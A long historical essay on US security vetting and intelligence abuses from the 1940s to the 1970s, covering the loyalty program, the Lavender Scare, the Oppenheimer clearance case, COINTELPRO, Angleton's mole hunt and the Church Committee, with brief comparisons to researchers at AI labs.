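Soviet spies did work inside the US government in the 1940s. Working largely from decrypted Soviet cables, the historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr counted about 350 people in the United States who had secret ties to Soviet intelligence in that decade. Others dispute some of the names, and many of the 350 never worked for the government, but several held responsible posts in the Treasury, the State Department and the wartime intelligence service.

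Defectors and codebreakers exposed most of the Soviet spies in the US government. Elizabeth Bentley, a courier for Soviet intelligence, went to the FBI in 1945 and named dozens of sources, including a group around Nathan Gregory Silvermaster, a government economist. Moscow then shut down much of its American network, so the worst of the penetration was probably over by the time Truman signed his loyalty order.

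The codebreakers worked on a secret US Army project later known as Venona. Their decrypts led the FBI to Judith Coplon, a political analyst at the Justice Department. She had kept her job and her access to FBI reports after the loyalty program began. FBI agents arrested her in March 1949 while she was meeting a Soviet official.

The program did have one good chance to catch someone whom Bentley had named. William Remington, an economist at the Commerce Department, lost before a regional loyalty board but won his appeal in 1949 because the Loyalty Review Board would not rely on the uncorroborated word of an accuser who refused to be cross-examined. A jury later convicted Remington of perjury for denying that he had given Bentley secret information. Hiding an accuser from the accused can therefore also help a guilty person, because a careful board will give less weight to untested testimony.

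Klaus Fuchs did more damage, though he never worked for the US government and the loyalty program did not cover him. He was a German physicist and Communist who fled to Britain in 1933 and later joined its atomic weapons research. The British security service had a report of his Communist past but gave it little weight because it came from a German consulate under the Nazis. Officials cleared him more than once because they needed his skills and saw no sign of trouble. The Americans accepted Britain's assurance and let him work at Los Alamos, where he passed details of the bomb's design to Harry Gold, a Soviet courier. Venona decrypts pointed to Fuchs in 1949, and he confessed in January 1950. His confession helped the FBI find Gold, who led them to others.

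Fuchs's case partly supports the loyalty program's approach. Its crude test of political associations would have flagged him, while the more discriminating British judgment let him through. But when the base rate is low, meaning that few of the people under scrutiny are spies, even an accurate test flags mostly innocent people. Suppose that 200 of the two million federal employees had been spies, and that investigators could identify 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of everyone else. They would have flagged 180 spies and about 20,000 innocent people. A past interest in communism was a far worse test, because many people had joined left-wing groups during the Depression and the wartime alliance with Moscow, and very few of them spied. Turning away many innocent candidates to exclude one Fuchs might be worth it for a few hundred people designing atomic bombs, but it is much harder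 to justify for two million clerks, inspectors and training officers.

### The removal of gay employees

Agencies had been dismissing gay employees for years before Eisenhower's order. In 1950 a State Department official told senators that the department had let go a group of 91 people as security risks, and that most of them were homosexual. The campaign that followed is now known as the Lavender Scare. Officials argued that foreign agents could blackmail gay employees by threatening to expose them. A Senate inquiry that year endorsed the argument but found no American official who had betrayed secrets because of such blackmail.

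Alpha History's *Executive Order 10450 on government employees (1953)* describes how the government used Eisenhower's order to purge gay employees on this theory. Estimates of how many lost their jobs range from about 5,000, the figure associated with the historian David K. Johnson, to tens of thousands. The range is wide because many people resigned quietly and managers often recorded a different reason for the departure. The Civil Service Commission's *Security Requirements for Government Employment* broke down terminations and resignations by type of derogatory information, but that count excludes anyone who left before the government had a file on them.

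The policy of dismissing gay employees increased the risk of blackmail, because exposure was a threat largely when it meant losing one's job. Investigators also gained the same power over gay employees that they feared a foreign agent might get, and they often pressed suspects to name others. Gay employees therefore had strong reason not to report a blackmail attempt to the security office.

For a long time, no check stopped the government from excluding gay employees. The Army Map Service dismissed Frank Kameny, an astronomer, in 1957. He fought his case as far as the Supreme Court, which declined to hear it in 1961. The Civil Service Commission kept its general ban on gay employees until 1975, and it was 1995 before a president forbade agencies to refuse a security clearance solely because of sexual orientation.

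### Bailey's lawsuit and the case for secret informants

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, made the best argument for the program when it ruled against Bailey in 1950. The country faced an adversary that had succeeded by placing sympathizers inside governments. If the president had to name every informant before removing a suspect, he would have to either keep people he reasonably distrusted or expose the sources who had helped find them. Informants who expected exposure might stop coming forward. And the Constitution gives nobody a right to a government job, so the court thought the president could act on less evidence than a criminal trial requires. The judges accepted that officials might abuse this power, but said this possibility did not make it invalid.

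Venona makes this argument stronger than it looked at the time. The government could not have shown an accused spy a decrypted cable without telling Moscow that it had broken the code. (Moscow had in fact learned of the project from its own agents, but American officials did not know that for some time.)

The argument is much weaker in Bailey's own case. She had no access to state secrets, and Edgerton could not see how an unpatriotic person in her job could do substantial harm. The reports against her also came from people who claimed to know about her politics. These people might have been right or might have been rivals in the union, and cross-examination is a good way to test such evidence.

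The court upheld her dismissal but struck down a three-year ban on federal employment, which it considered a punishment that required a trial. In April 1951 the Supreme Court left this ruling in place in *Bailey v. Richardson* by a tied vote, without an opinion. Justice Tom Clark, who had pressed for a strict loyalty program as attorney general, took no part.

### What the Supreme Court changed

Over the rest of the decade the Supreme Court ruled against the government several times, always on narrow grounds. It never decided whether the Constitution entitles an employee to face secret accusers.

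The Supreme Court's *Peters v. Hobby* (1955) concerned John Peters, a Yale professor of medicine who advised a federal health agency. The agency's board had cleared him twice, the second time after eighteen witnesses spoke for him. The Loyalty Review Board then reopened the case on its own initiative, found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty and barred him from federal service for three years. The Court held that Truman's order let the Loyalty Review Board hear appeals only from employees who had lost, so it had no power to overturn a decision in an employee's favor. The ruling cleared Peters's record, but by then his appointment had run out and the Loyalty Review Board no longer existed.

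The next year's decision, *Cole v. Young* (1956), affected many more people. A 1950 law had let the heads of certain departments suspend employees at once and dismiss them without outside review when national security required it, and Eisenhower had extended this power to all departments. The case concerned a food and drug inspector, a military veteran whom the government had removed because of his alleged associations. The Supreme Court ruled that "national security" in the 1950 law covered only jobs that directly affect the nation's safety. Employees in other jobs, probably most of the civil service, regained their ordinary protections against dismissal. The decision rested on the law's wording, which Congress could have changed.

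John Service, a diplomat and China specialist, won his Supreme Court case in 1957. His wartime reports had criticized America's Chinese allies, and he had shared some of his papers with the editor of a left-wing magazine. The State Department cleared him, but the Loyalty Review Board found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty, and he lost his post in 1951. As Handler explains, the Court held that the department had broken its own procedures. Handler argues from cases like this that the program strengthened civil servants' legal protections, since agencies now had to follow their own written rules. That may well be true of the civil service as a whole, but Service waited more than five years for the ruling.

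William Greene worked for a private company, so his case is closer than the others to that of an engineer at an AI lab. He was the general manager of a firm that built flight simulators and rocket launchers for the Navy. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), a board restored his security clearance in January 1952 after a hearing, but the Navy secretary withdrew his access in April 1953 without a hearing. The company had no work for him without that access, and his income fell from $18,000 a year to about $4,400 as a draftsman.

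Most of the charges against Greene concerned his former wife's politics and friends. They also cited a 1947 dinner that several Supreme Court justices had attended. At his hearing, a year after he lost his job, the board asked his witnesses, among other things, whether his former wife received dinner guests in overalls. But Greene had also known Silvermaster, the economist Bentley had named, though Greene's side pointed out that Silvermaster was his wife's boss. That connection was worth asking about, and cross-examining a witness could have helped to explain it. Neither Greene nor the board ever saw his accusers, and the board relied on investigators' summaries.

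In June 1959, more than six years after Greene lost his job, the Supreme Court ruled for him. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that when the government seriously injures someone on the basis of disputed facts, it must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it is untrue. But the Court held only that neither Congress nor the president had explicitly authorized a program without cross-examination. Clark, the only dissenter, replied that nobody has a constitutional right to the government's secrets, and that the government grants access to them for its own benefit and may withdraw it at any time. He was probably right about access, but he passed over the fact that losing it had shut Greene out of his profession.

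### The hearing that contractors' employees gained

The ruling left the president free to authorize a program explicitly, and Eisenhower did so eight months later with Executive Order 10865, issued on February 20, 1960. The order covers people in private industry who need access to classified information. Before the government makes a final decision to refuse or withdraw that access, it must give the person written reasons, time to answer, a hearing with a lawyer, and a written decision on each allegation. The person may also cross-examine those who made damaging statements.

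The exceptions are large. A department can rely on a secret intelligence informant if its head certifies that naming the informant would do substantial harm. It can also use a statement from an ordinary witness who cannot appear for a reason the department head considers good enough. In both cases the person gets a summary, and only the department head, after personally reviewing the case, may rule against them. This at least makes it harder for a senior official to blame an anonymous board. But most of the departments had no power to compel witnesses to attend. Section 9 also lets a department head skip the whole procedure if they judge that national security requires it, and that judgment cannot be appealed.

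The order also states that losing access is not a finding of disloyalty, which spares people some of the stigma that followed Bailey. The order came too late for J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had lost his clearance in 1954. Since 1988, courts have been much less willing to question the government's judgment about who should hold a clearance.

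## The removal of Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, and after the war he became the US government's best-known scientific adviser. In June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons, decided not to restore his security clearance. By then he had spent nearly five years arguing with powerful officials about how the country should arm itself, and one of those officials had become the AEC's chairman. Of the older cases, this one is the most similar to a senior AI researcher losing access while in dispute with the people in charge.

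### Oppenheimer's advice and Lewis Strauss

Oppenheimer chaired the AEC's General Advisory Committee, a panel of nine outside experts. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the AEC asked the panel whether to rush development of a hydrogen bomb, which could be far more powerful. Nobody yet had a workable design. The eight members who met that October unanimously advised against a crash program, on moral and political grounds as well as technical ones. President Truman ordered the work to continue anyway. When physicists found a promising design in 1951, Oppenheimer accepted that the bomb was feasible.

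Oppenheimer later annoyed the Air Force by recommending small battlefield weapons and better air defenses, which competed with its long-range bombers for money. He also wanted the government to tell the public more about the arms race.

As an AEC commissioner in 1949, Lewis Strauss pushed hard for the hydrogen bomb. He also had a personal grievance against Oppenheimer, who at a congressional hearing that year had ridiculed his objections to exporting radioactive isotopes. Strauss became President Eisenhower's adviser on atomic energy in March 1953 and chairman of the AEC that July. According to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online account that reproduces many of the case's documents, Strauss told Eisenhower that he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the program. Physics Today's *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954) reported that Strauss took steps toward a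 new investigation four days after becoming chairman.

Strauss seems to have sincerely distrusted Oppenheimer. He once told J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, that a former AEC chairman had bought a house through a firm called the Jaro Corporation. Strauss found the name's resemblance to Oppenheimer's initials, J.R.O., "interesting", according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Sixteen*.

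### From Borden's letter to the final vote

On November 7, 1953, William Borden, who had recently run the staff of Congress's atomic energy committee, wrote to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Borden had studied Oppenheimer's security file for years and had little new to report. The FBI thought he had distorted many facts, though it still considered Oppenheimer a serious threat. Eisenhower worried that the charge might be true, and his staff feared that Senator Joseph McCarthy would use it against them. On December 3, the president ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and the nation's secrets.

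Strauss and Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager, hoped Oppenheimer would leave quietly. On December 21 they showed him a list of charges, discussed resignation, and gave him less than a day to decide. He refused, because resigning would have meant agreeing that he was unfit to serve. Nichols then sent him the formal charges and suspended his clearance.

A three-man board held a closed hearing from April 12 to May 6, 1954. Its members were Gordon Gray, a university president; Thomas Morgan, a retired industrialist; and Ward Evans, a chemist. After hearing 40 witnesses, they voted 2 to 1 against restoring the clearance. Evans dissented, pointing out that the AEC had known of most of the charges when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947. On June 29 the AEC's commissioners voted 4 to 1 against him, with the physicist Henry Smyth dissenting.

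His consulting contract would have expired the next day, and he would then have had no need for a clearance. In March his lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had suggested that the AEC restore the clearance and not consult Oppenheimer before the contract expired. Strauss and Nichols refused. The AEC could therefore have stopped taking Oppenheimer's advice without declaring him a security risk, but its leaders wanted him either to resign or to face a formal verdict.

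The verdict also weakened him as a public critic, because he could no longer see the evidence on Soviet progress. In July 1953 he had written in the journal Foreign Affairs that two veterans of the wartime bomb project were misleading the public about that progress because they had lost the same access.

### Charges about honesty and charges about advice

Twenty-three of Nichols's 24 charges concerned Oppenheimer's left-wing associations up to 1946 and what he had said about them. His wife, his brother and a former fiancée had all been Communists, and he had given money to causes through the party until 1942. The remaining charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral and other grounds, continued to oppose it after Truman decided to develop it, and persuaded other scientists not to work on it. Nichols later wrote that he had not been happy about including that charge.

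The board unanimously found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet. It also rejected the most serious parts of the hydrogen bomb charge, finding that he had neither openly opposed the program nor refused to cooperate after Truman's decision. But Gray and Morgan counted his attitude against him, writing that the project would have gone ahead with "considerably more vigor" if he had been enthusiastic. They also worried, in a passage quoted in Time's *THE ATOM*, that he had exercised "highly persuasive influence" on matters where his convictions were not necessarily technical, or not necessarily tied to America's "strongest offensive military interests".

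Advisers could hardly meet that standard. They are supposed to be persuasive, and the AEC had asked Oppenheimer's panel whether to pursue a weapon, which is partly a moral and political question. Garrison asked how a scientist could risk advising the government if a security board might later weigh their enthusiasm for official policy.

The commissioners dropped this part of the case. In the Atomic Energy Commission's majority opinion (1954), Strauss and two other commissioners acknowledged that Oppenheimer was "entitled to his opinion" on the hydrogen bomb and said that neither they nor the board had attached importance to those opinions. Their claim about the board is hard to reconcile with what Gray and Morgan wrote. The commissioners might have answered that the board objected to his conduct, not his views, but that conduct was largely his failure to promote a program he had advised against.

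### The case for the decision

The majority rested its decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations, and its best evidence was the Chevalier affair. In late 1942 or early 1943, Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French at Berkeley, told Oppenheimer that a chemical engineer named George Eltenton could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused outright. Eight months after the approach, by the majority's count, he went to Army security officers on his own initiative and named Eltenton. But he withheld Chevalier's name for almost four more months, until his superior ordered him to give it. He also claimed that three people had been approached, but later said there had been only one.

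At the hearing Oppenheimer agreed that he had told the Army a "whole fabrication and tissue of lies". The majority reasoned that he had committed either a crime by lying to the officers in 1943 or perjury in 1954. He also admitted that his silence had impeded an espionage investigation. In December 1953, while Strauss was preparing the charges, Oppenheimer had visited Chevalier in Paris.

This argument is serious because security officers rely on people with access to report approaches truthfully, and a junior engineer who invented a story about one would probably not have kept a clearance. General Leslie Groves, who had insisted on clearing Oppenheimer in 1943 because the bomb project needed him, testified that he would not clear him under the rules of 1954, which Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 had tightened. The historian Barton Bernstein has argued that the government protected Oppenheimer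 for a surprisingly long time. Some historians also believe that Oppenheimer had secretly belonged to the Communist Party, which he always denied.

Smyth (1954) gave the best reply, in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*. He called the Chevalier lie "inexcusable" but noted that Oppenheimer had done nothing similar in the 11 years since. For much of that time, government agents had followed him, opened his mail and listened to his calls without finding that he had disclosed any secrets. Smyth wrote that the security system was "nothing to worship", and he held that character and associations counted only if they made a disclosure more likely.

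Smyth also went through the majority's other examples of dishonesty, most of which were weaker:

- Two charges that he had lied about knowing Communists depended partly on a garbled transcript.
- A third concerned his support for letting a former student return to the bomb project. Smyth put the contradictions in his testimony down to errors of memory.
- A fourth concerned a letter to a newspaper, which the majority thought contradicted his testimony to Congress about a colleague. Smyth read it as a defense of the colleague's right to teach.
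- The last came from the hydrogen bomb debate itself. Oppenheimer had not told the AEC about a letter in which an absent panel member, Glenn Seaborg, leaned toward developing the bomb. But he had left the letter in the files he handed over to the AEC, which would have been an odd way to hide it.

Later evidence supports Smyth on the question of spying. In 2009, John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, the historians who counted the Soviet sources of the 1940s, concluded with Alexander Vassiliev that Soviet intelligence had repeatedly tried to recruit Oppenheimer and failed.

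The Chevalier charge was true and might have justified removing Oppenheimer in 1943 or 1947, but it doesn't explain why the AEC acted in 1953. The hearing did bring out important facts and test old allegations under oath for the first time, as the majority said, but the AEC had decided to hold it before it had those facts. The bigger changes by then were the stricter rules, the fear of McCarthy and the arrival of a chairman who wanted Oppenheimer gone.

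### How the process favored Strauss

On paper, Oppenheimer had much better protection than Dorothy Bailey had in her loyalty case. He had four lawyers and could cross-examine every witness who appeared against him. The commissioners said he had received a "just hearing". They did not mention that Strauss could follow the defense's preparations, and most of them apparently did not know it.

The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's telephones and reported his conversations with his lawyers. According to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the FBI also bugged the office where he had gone for legal advice on December 21. The same account quotes the historian Priscilla McMillan's finding that an FBI liaison carried at least 273 wiretap reports to Strauss or to Roger Robb, the trial lawyer who presented the AEC's case, in the first half of 1954.

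The taps produced "absolutely no information of security interest", according to an agent's report in Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Seventeen*, where the historian Gregg Herken quotes the FBI's internal memos. Another memo shows that officials had debated stopping the taps because they disclosed contacts between Oppenheimer and his attorneys. The officials continued because Strauss found the information valuable. He told the FBI that it let the AEC know in advance "of the moves he [Oppenheimer] was contemplating". The FBI worried mainly that Oppenheimer's side would discover the surveillance and publicize it.

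Strauss picked the board members, who spent a week before the hearing reading the files with Robb and without the defense. Gray was passing Robb damaging information about Oppenheimer before the first witness appeared. The board said it read about 3,000 pages of files, roughly the same length as the hearing testimony. The defense could not see the FBI reports in those files. Nichols refused Garrison's requests for documents, some of which Robb then used to surprise witnesses.

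Garrison was partly to blame for his team's lack of access to classified material. The AEC had offered to process a clearance for him in January, but he declined and changed his mind only in late March. Robb had received his clearance in eight days, but Strauss told Nichols not to give Garrison the same emergency treatment. As a result, the defense lawyers had to leave the room at least three times when the board discussed secrets.

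The same officials also controlled what happened after the hearing. Nichols, who had signed the charges, told Oppenheimer in a letter of May 28 that he could ask a second board to review the case, after which Nichols would make his own recommendation and the AEC would decide (Nichols, 1954). Oppenheimer waived the review and asked for a quick decision. The commissioners refused to hear oral argument, as a separate opinion from the AEC confirms. In his recommendation, Nichols called Oppenheimer a Communist in all but party membership. This went well beyond the board's findings, and the defense never had a chance to respond.

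Strauss then voted on a case he had helped build. According to DocsTeach's *Oppenheimer admits lying during investigation* (1954), he had written to Eisenhower on April 16, during the first week of the hearing, to report that Oppenheimer had admitted lying. His influence does not fully explain the result, because three other commissioners voted with him, but the taps had helped Robb shape the record they were judging.

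### Whether other scientists became afraid to advise

Many scientists expected the case to discourage honest advice. The American Institute of Physics published a statement warning that advisers might now give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". At Los Alamos, 494 scientists signed a petition, including more than 80% of those in the theoretical division. They accepted that the government could choose its advisers, but objected to the use of the security system to get rid of "a loyal but unwanted consultant". The University of Illinois chapter of the Federation of American Scientists predicted in its newsletter that physicists would soon face charges of associating with Oppenheimer.

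These protests are good evidence that scientists were angry but weaker evidence that any of them changed their advice, because nobody seems to have counted the experts who declined a government post or softened a report. Isidor Rabi and Hans Bethe both testified for Oppenheimer and went on advising the government, and in 1958 Bethe led a study for Eisenhower on a nuclear test ban, which Strauss opposed. Oppenheimer's biographers Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin therefore probably go too far in concluding that scientists could no longer dissent from policy and expect to stay on as advisers. But Rabi and Bethe were eminent enough to take the risk. A younger scientist with an ordinary clearance had more to fear, and some at Los Alamos reportedly did not sign the petition because they were afraid for their careers.

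Scientists also punished Oppenheimer's opponents. Many colleagues shunned Edward Teller, the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, after he testified that he would feel safer if the country's interests were in hands other than Oppenheimer's.

### The Senate vote of 1959 and the reversal of 2022

Eisenhower nominated Strauss as secretary of commerce, but the Senate rejected him in June 1959 by 49 votes to 46. Strauss's treatment of Oppenheimer contributed to his defeat, and David Hill, a physicist who had signed the Los Alamos petition, testified against him. Strauss had also made enemies over a disputed power contract and by seeming evasive with senators. The government gave Oppenheimer its Enrico Fermi Award for physics in 1963 but had not restored his clearance when he died in 1967.

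Historians and scientists campaigned for years to have the decision overturned. Two energy secretaries turned them down, and lawyers who helped the campaign thought no court could provide a remedy. On December 16, 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the AEC's work, vacated the decision. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) called the process flawed and said it had violated the AEC's own regulations. Granholm's order found that these violations had affected the proceeding's fairness.

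Bernstein called the order badly flawed and said it glossed over evidence of Oppenheimer's party membership. Granholm had not ruled on whether Oppenheimer deserved a clearance. She explained in the order that such decisions depend on judging whether witnesses are truthful, which the department could not do nearly seventy years later.

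## The FBI and CIA before the Church Committee

Two years after passing Strauss its reports on Oppenheimer's lawyers, the FBI began a secret program to break up the Communist Party from within. It later used similar methods against civil rights leaders, students and the Ku Klux Klan. Meanwhile, the CIA spied on Americans at home and searched its own staff for a Soviet mole. Congress and presidents had given both agencies their powers mainly to deal with foreign agents and violent crime. Much of what the public knows about the misuse of these powers comes from a Senate committee under Frank Church, which investigated the agencies in 1975 and 1976.

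### COINTELPRO

The FBI's COINTELPRO, short for counterintelligence program, began in 1956 by targeting the Communist Party. It expanded to the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, the Klan and similar groups in 1964, Black nationalists in 1967 and the student-led New Left in 1968. Headquarters approved about 2,370 actions. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) lists the program's purposes as protecting national security, preventing violence, and "maintaining the existing social and political order", the last of which could cover almost any protest movement.

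The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) describes the FBI's methods:

- Agents attacked people's politics anonymously so that their employers would fire them.
- They wrote to spouses alleging affairs. One field office reported that its letter had "contributed very strongly" to the end of a marriage.
- They falsely labeled members of violent groups as government informants, which could get a person beaten or killed.
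- They told the leader of a Chicago street gang that the Black Panthers planned to kill him, hoping he would retaliate.

FBI officials chose these methods partly because they thought court decisions had made prosecution too hard. They could send an anonymous letter without evidence that would stand up in court, and a target who didn't know who sent it could not challenge it.

The program drew on the FBI's domestic intelligence files. Headquarters held more than 500,000 of them and opened 65,000 in 1972 alone. Most of the information came from informants, who were used in 83% of a sample of cases, compared with 5% for wiretaps and bugs. The FBI opened files on the campus politics of thousands of students so that the information would be available if they ever applied for a government job.

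Despite this effort, the FBI caught few people. It conducted over 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives between 1960 and 1974, but prosecutors had charged nobody since 1957 under the laws against planning or advocating the government's overthrow. Congress's auditors found that 1.3% of the 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations they reviewed from 1974 led to a conviction. The Church Committee credited the FBI with exposing foreign agents and preventing some serious violence, and the Klan was a real danger. But these successes came from investigations focused on spies and violent people. They don't justify watching the NAACP, the civil rights organization, for more than 25 years after an early report that it avoided Communists.

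### The campaign against Martin Luther King

The FBI became interested in Martin Luther King because it suspected that the Communist Party was steering him through one of his advisers, Stanley Levison. The suspicion was not absurd, since Levison had earlier helped manage the party's money. Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on King in October 1963.

Two months earlier, the FBI's Domestic Intelligence Division had judged Communist attempts to influence the civil rights movement an "obvious failure". J. Edgar Hoover, who had run the FBI since 1924, rejected the assessment. The division, whose analysts depended on Hoover for their careers, then reversed itself, though the Church Committee found no significant change in the facts. Hoover later told Congress that Communist influence on the movement was "vitally important".

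After King's speech at the March on Washington, the FBI's Domestic Intelligence Division called him the country's "most dangerous and effective Negro leader". The FBI bugged his hotel rooms and tried to discredit him with officials, churches, universities, foreign leaders and the press. In November 1964 it mailed him a recording from the bugs with an anonymous note. King and his advisers understood the note as a threat to release the recording unless he killed himself.

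King carried on despite the threat, but nobody outside the FBI stopped the campaign against him, which lasted until his murder in 1968. Nicholas Katzenbach, then acting attorney general, learned that the FBI was offering reporters recordings of King, and later testified that he had warned President Johnson. The reporters declined to use the material but didn't tell the public about the offer.

### Hoover's files on politicians

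Hoover kept some of his most sensitive papers in his own office, outside the FBI's main filing system. When he died in May 1972, his secretary, Helen Gandy, destroyed the files he had labeled personal. She told Congress they held only private letters, but nobody can now check her claim. Another set of files, marked "Official and Confidential", survived. Attorney General Edward Levi told Congress in 1975 that those files included derogatory information about some of its members.

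It is harder to establish how far Hoover used such material as leverage. William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's intelligence work for ten years, claimed that when Hoover learned something damaging about a senator, he sent an agent to tell the senator politely that the FBI had it. But Sullivan had a grudge, because Hoover had forced him out in 1971. In March 1962 Hoover had lunch with President Kennedy, a few weeks after telling Kennedy's staff that a woman in contact with the president also knew a Mafia boss. The last call on record between her and the White House was that day. No record of the lunch conversation is known, and it would have been proper for the FBI's director to warn the president.

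The best evidence concerns Richard Nixon. As president, he had authorized wiretaps on officials and journalists, which gave the White House political and personal information unrelated to national security. In 1971 Sullivan warned the Justice Department that Hoover might use the records of those taps against Nixon, and the White House moved the records to its own safe. That October Nixon told aides that if they forced Hoover out, Hoover might bring the president down with him, and Hoover kept his job.

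Hoover may never have threatened Nixon. He didn't need to, because a president who asks a security chief for an improper favor gives the chief leverage over him. Hoover was also popular with voters and useful to presidents, which would probably explain much of his 48 years in office even if he had never blackmailed anyone.

### Operation CHAOS

The law that created the CIA in 1947 denied it police powers and any role in internal security. In 1967, the CIA set up Operation CHAOS because President Johnson wanted to know whether foreign governments were behind the protests against the Vietnam War. By 1973 the operation had indexed about 300,000 names and opened files on some 7,200 Americans and more than 100 domestic groups.

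The CIA told Johnson and Nixon that it had found no significant foreign control of the protests. Neither president was satisfied, so the agency kept looking. In 1971 a group of mid-level CIA officers raised concerns about the agency's domestic work, but its director, Richard Helms, let Operation CHAOS continue.

CHAOS belonged to the CIA's Counterintelligence Staff, the office responsible for protecting the agency from foreign spies. The same staff ran most of a program that opened nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973, including one addressed to Nixon during his 1968 campaign. James Angleton had headed the staff since 1954.

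### Angleton's search for a mole

Angleton had good reason to believe in moles. He had known Kim Philby, the senior British intelligence officer who turned out to be a Soviet agent, and the Venona decrypts had shown how many Americans had helped Moscow. In December 1961 Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer, defected to the CIA. He said the Soviets had an agent in or near the CIA who had worked in Germany, used the code name Sasha, and had a surname beginning with K.

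Angleton came to trust Golitsyn almost completely and let him study CIA officers' files to look for suspects. The first suspect was Peter Karlow, a decorated veteran of the Second World War who had served in Germany and whose family name had once been Klibanski. Investigators found no proof against him, but when Karlow asked for his job back, Angleton insisted that he had not been exonerated. The CIA forced him to resign in 1963, according to The Intercept's *How the CIA Writes History* (2016).

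Others kept their jobs, but their careers stalled. Paul Garbler, the CIA's first station chief in Moscow, was posted to Trinidad. Richard Kovich, who had handled Soviet agents, stopped getting promotions. For years neither man knew why. The CIA's director could dismiss any employee when he thought it advisable in the national interest. Officers under suspicion got no statement of charges and no hearing, so unlike Dorothy Bailey, they might not even know they were accused.

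The writer David Wise counted more than 120 people whose careers the CIA's mole hunt damaged or destroyed, according to Deseret News' *20-Year Search for CIA Moles Was Shattering*. Other accounts describe about 40 officers under investigation. The count depends on whether it includes unexplained missed promotions, and the CIA has never published a full list.

The hunt found no mole on the CIA's staff. Sasha does seem to have existed, but he was a contract agent in Berlin, Alexander Kopatzky, later known as Igor Orlov. Soviet files that came to the West in the 1990s indicate that he worked for the KGB. So Golitsyn's clue may have been partly true and still led investigators to the wrong people. Meanwhile, Angleton was looking for Soviet agents who fitted Golitsyn's description. That description didn't fit Larry Wu-tai Chin, a translator in the CIA's broadcast-monitoring service who spied for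 China from the 1950s until he retired in 1981.

The hunt also damaged the CIA's work against the Soviet Union. Golitsyn had warned that Moscow would send false defectors. When Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, defected in 1964 and contradicted Golitsyn, the CIA locked Nosenko up for more than three years without charge. It later decided he was genuine. In Norway, Golitsyn's information led to the arrest of an innocent embassy secretary, while the real spy at the same embassy kept working until 1977. Some writers say Angleton effectively shut down CIA operations against the Soviets for years. CIA's *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, a study of the literature about him, warns that such accounts often contradict one another and are hard to verify. His defenders think he protected more operations than he harmed.

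One of Angleton's own staff eventually concluded that Angleton must be the mole, since nobody else had done the agency so much damage. This followed the same reasoning as the rest of the hunt, and there was no good evidence for it either.

William Colby, the CIA's director, forced Angleton out in December 1974. In 1980, Congress passed a law that let the CIA compensate people whose careers it had wrongly harmed. Officers called it the Mole Relief Act. Karlow received close to $500,000 in 1989, 26 years after he lost his job. Payments to others remain mostly secret.

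Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the British prime minister, argues in *People, ideas, machines VIII* that the reaction against Angleton weakened counterintelligence and led to disasters. In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer responsible for Soviet counterintelligence, began selling Moscow the names of Soviets who were spying for the United States, and the agency took nine years to catch him. People who remembered Angleton may have been slow to suspect a colleague, but poor management and Ames's own position also explain much of the delay.

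### Why oversight failed for so long

Most victims didn't know what had happened to them, and those who did could rarely prove it. The Army had kept files on an estimated 100,000 Americans. In 1972 the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a lawsuit over the Army's surveillance of civilians because the plaintiffs could not show that the surveillance had specifically harmed them.

Congress could have asked questions, but few members wanted to quarrel with FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, and the small subcommittees that handled the CIA's budget rarely met. Senator Leverett Saltonstall said in 1956 that CIA officials were willing to talk, but that members like him would rather not know.

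Presidents of both parties wanted the information these agencies collected. Franklin Roosevelt asked the FBI to file the names of people who sent telegrams opposing his defense policy. Lyndon Johnson had it run name checks on his critics and on his 1964 opponent's staff. Attorneys general were supposed to approve every wiretap in writing, but the Church Committee found many cases in which the FBI had ignored the rule. In 1970 the heads of the FBI and CIA falsely told Nixon in a signed report that the CIA had stopped opening mail.

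No outside body had the right to look at the files. Officials at the agencies worried mainly about getting caught, a risk they called "flap potential". Sullivan testified that he had never heard a colleague ask whether a course of action was legal.

### What broke the secrecy

On March 8, 1971, eight antiwar activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took more than a thousand documents. They mailed copies to newspapers and members of Congress. The Washington Post published a story about the documents despite the attorney general's request not to. One memo recommended more interviews with activists to make them think there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". Another document contained the word COINTELPRO, which nobody outside the FBI recognized.

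Hoover ended COINTELPRO within two months of the burglary, mainly because he feared further exposure. Carl Stern, a television reporter, then sued for documents explaining the term "COINTELPRO" and got the first of them in December 1973. The FBI never caught the burglars, and most of them identified themselves in 2014. A crime was therefore the check that ended a 15-year program, and the press and then a court followed it up.

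Watergate made Congress willing to go further. Nixon resigned in August 1974, and that December The New York Times revealed the CIA's domestic spying. Angleton lost his job within days. In January 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up Church's committee, which had staff, subpoena power and access to the agencies' files. The Intercept's *The Complex Legacy of CIA Counterintelligence Chief James Angleton* (2018) credits the inquiry with exposing assassination plots, drug experiments and the domestic programs.

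### The reforms

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Members with clearances and specialist staff could now routinely see secret programs. They still rely on the agencies to tell them which programs exist, and the CIA later searched computers that one of the committees was using.

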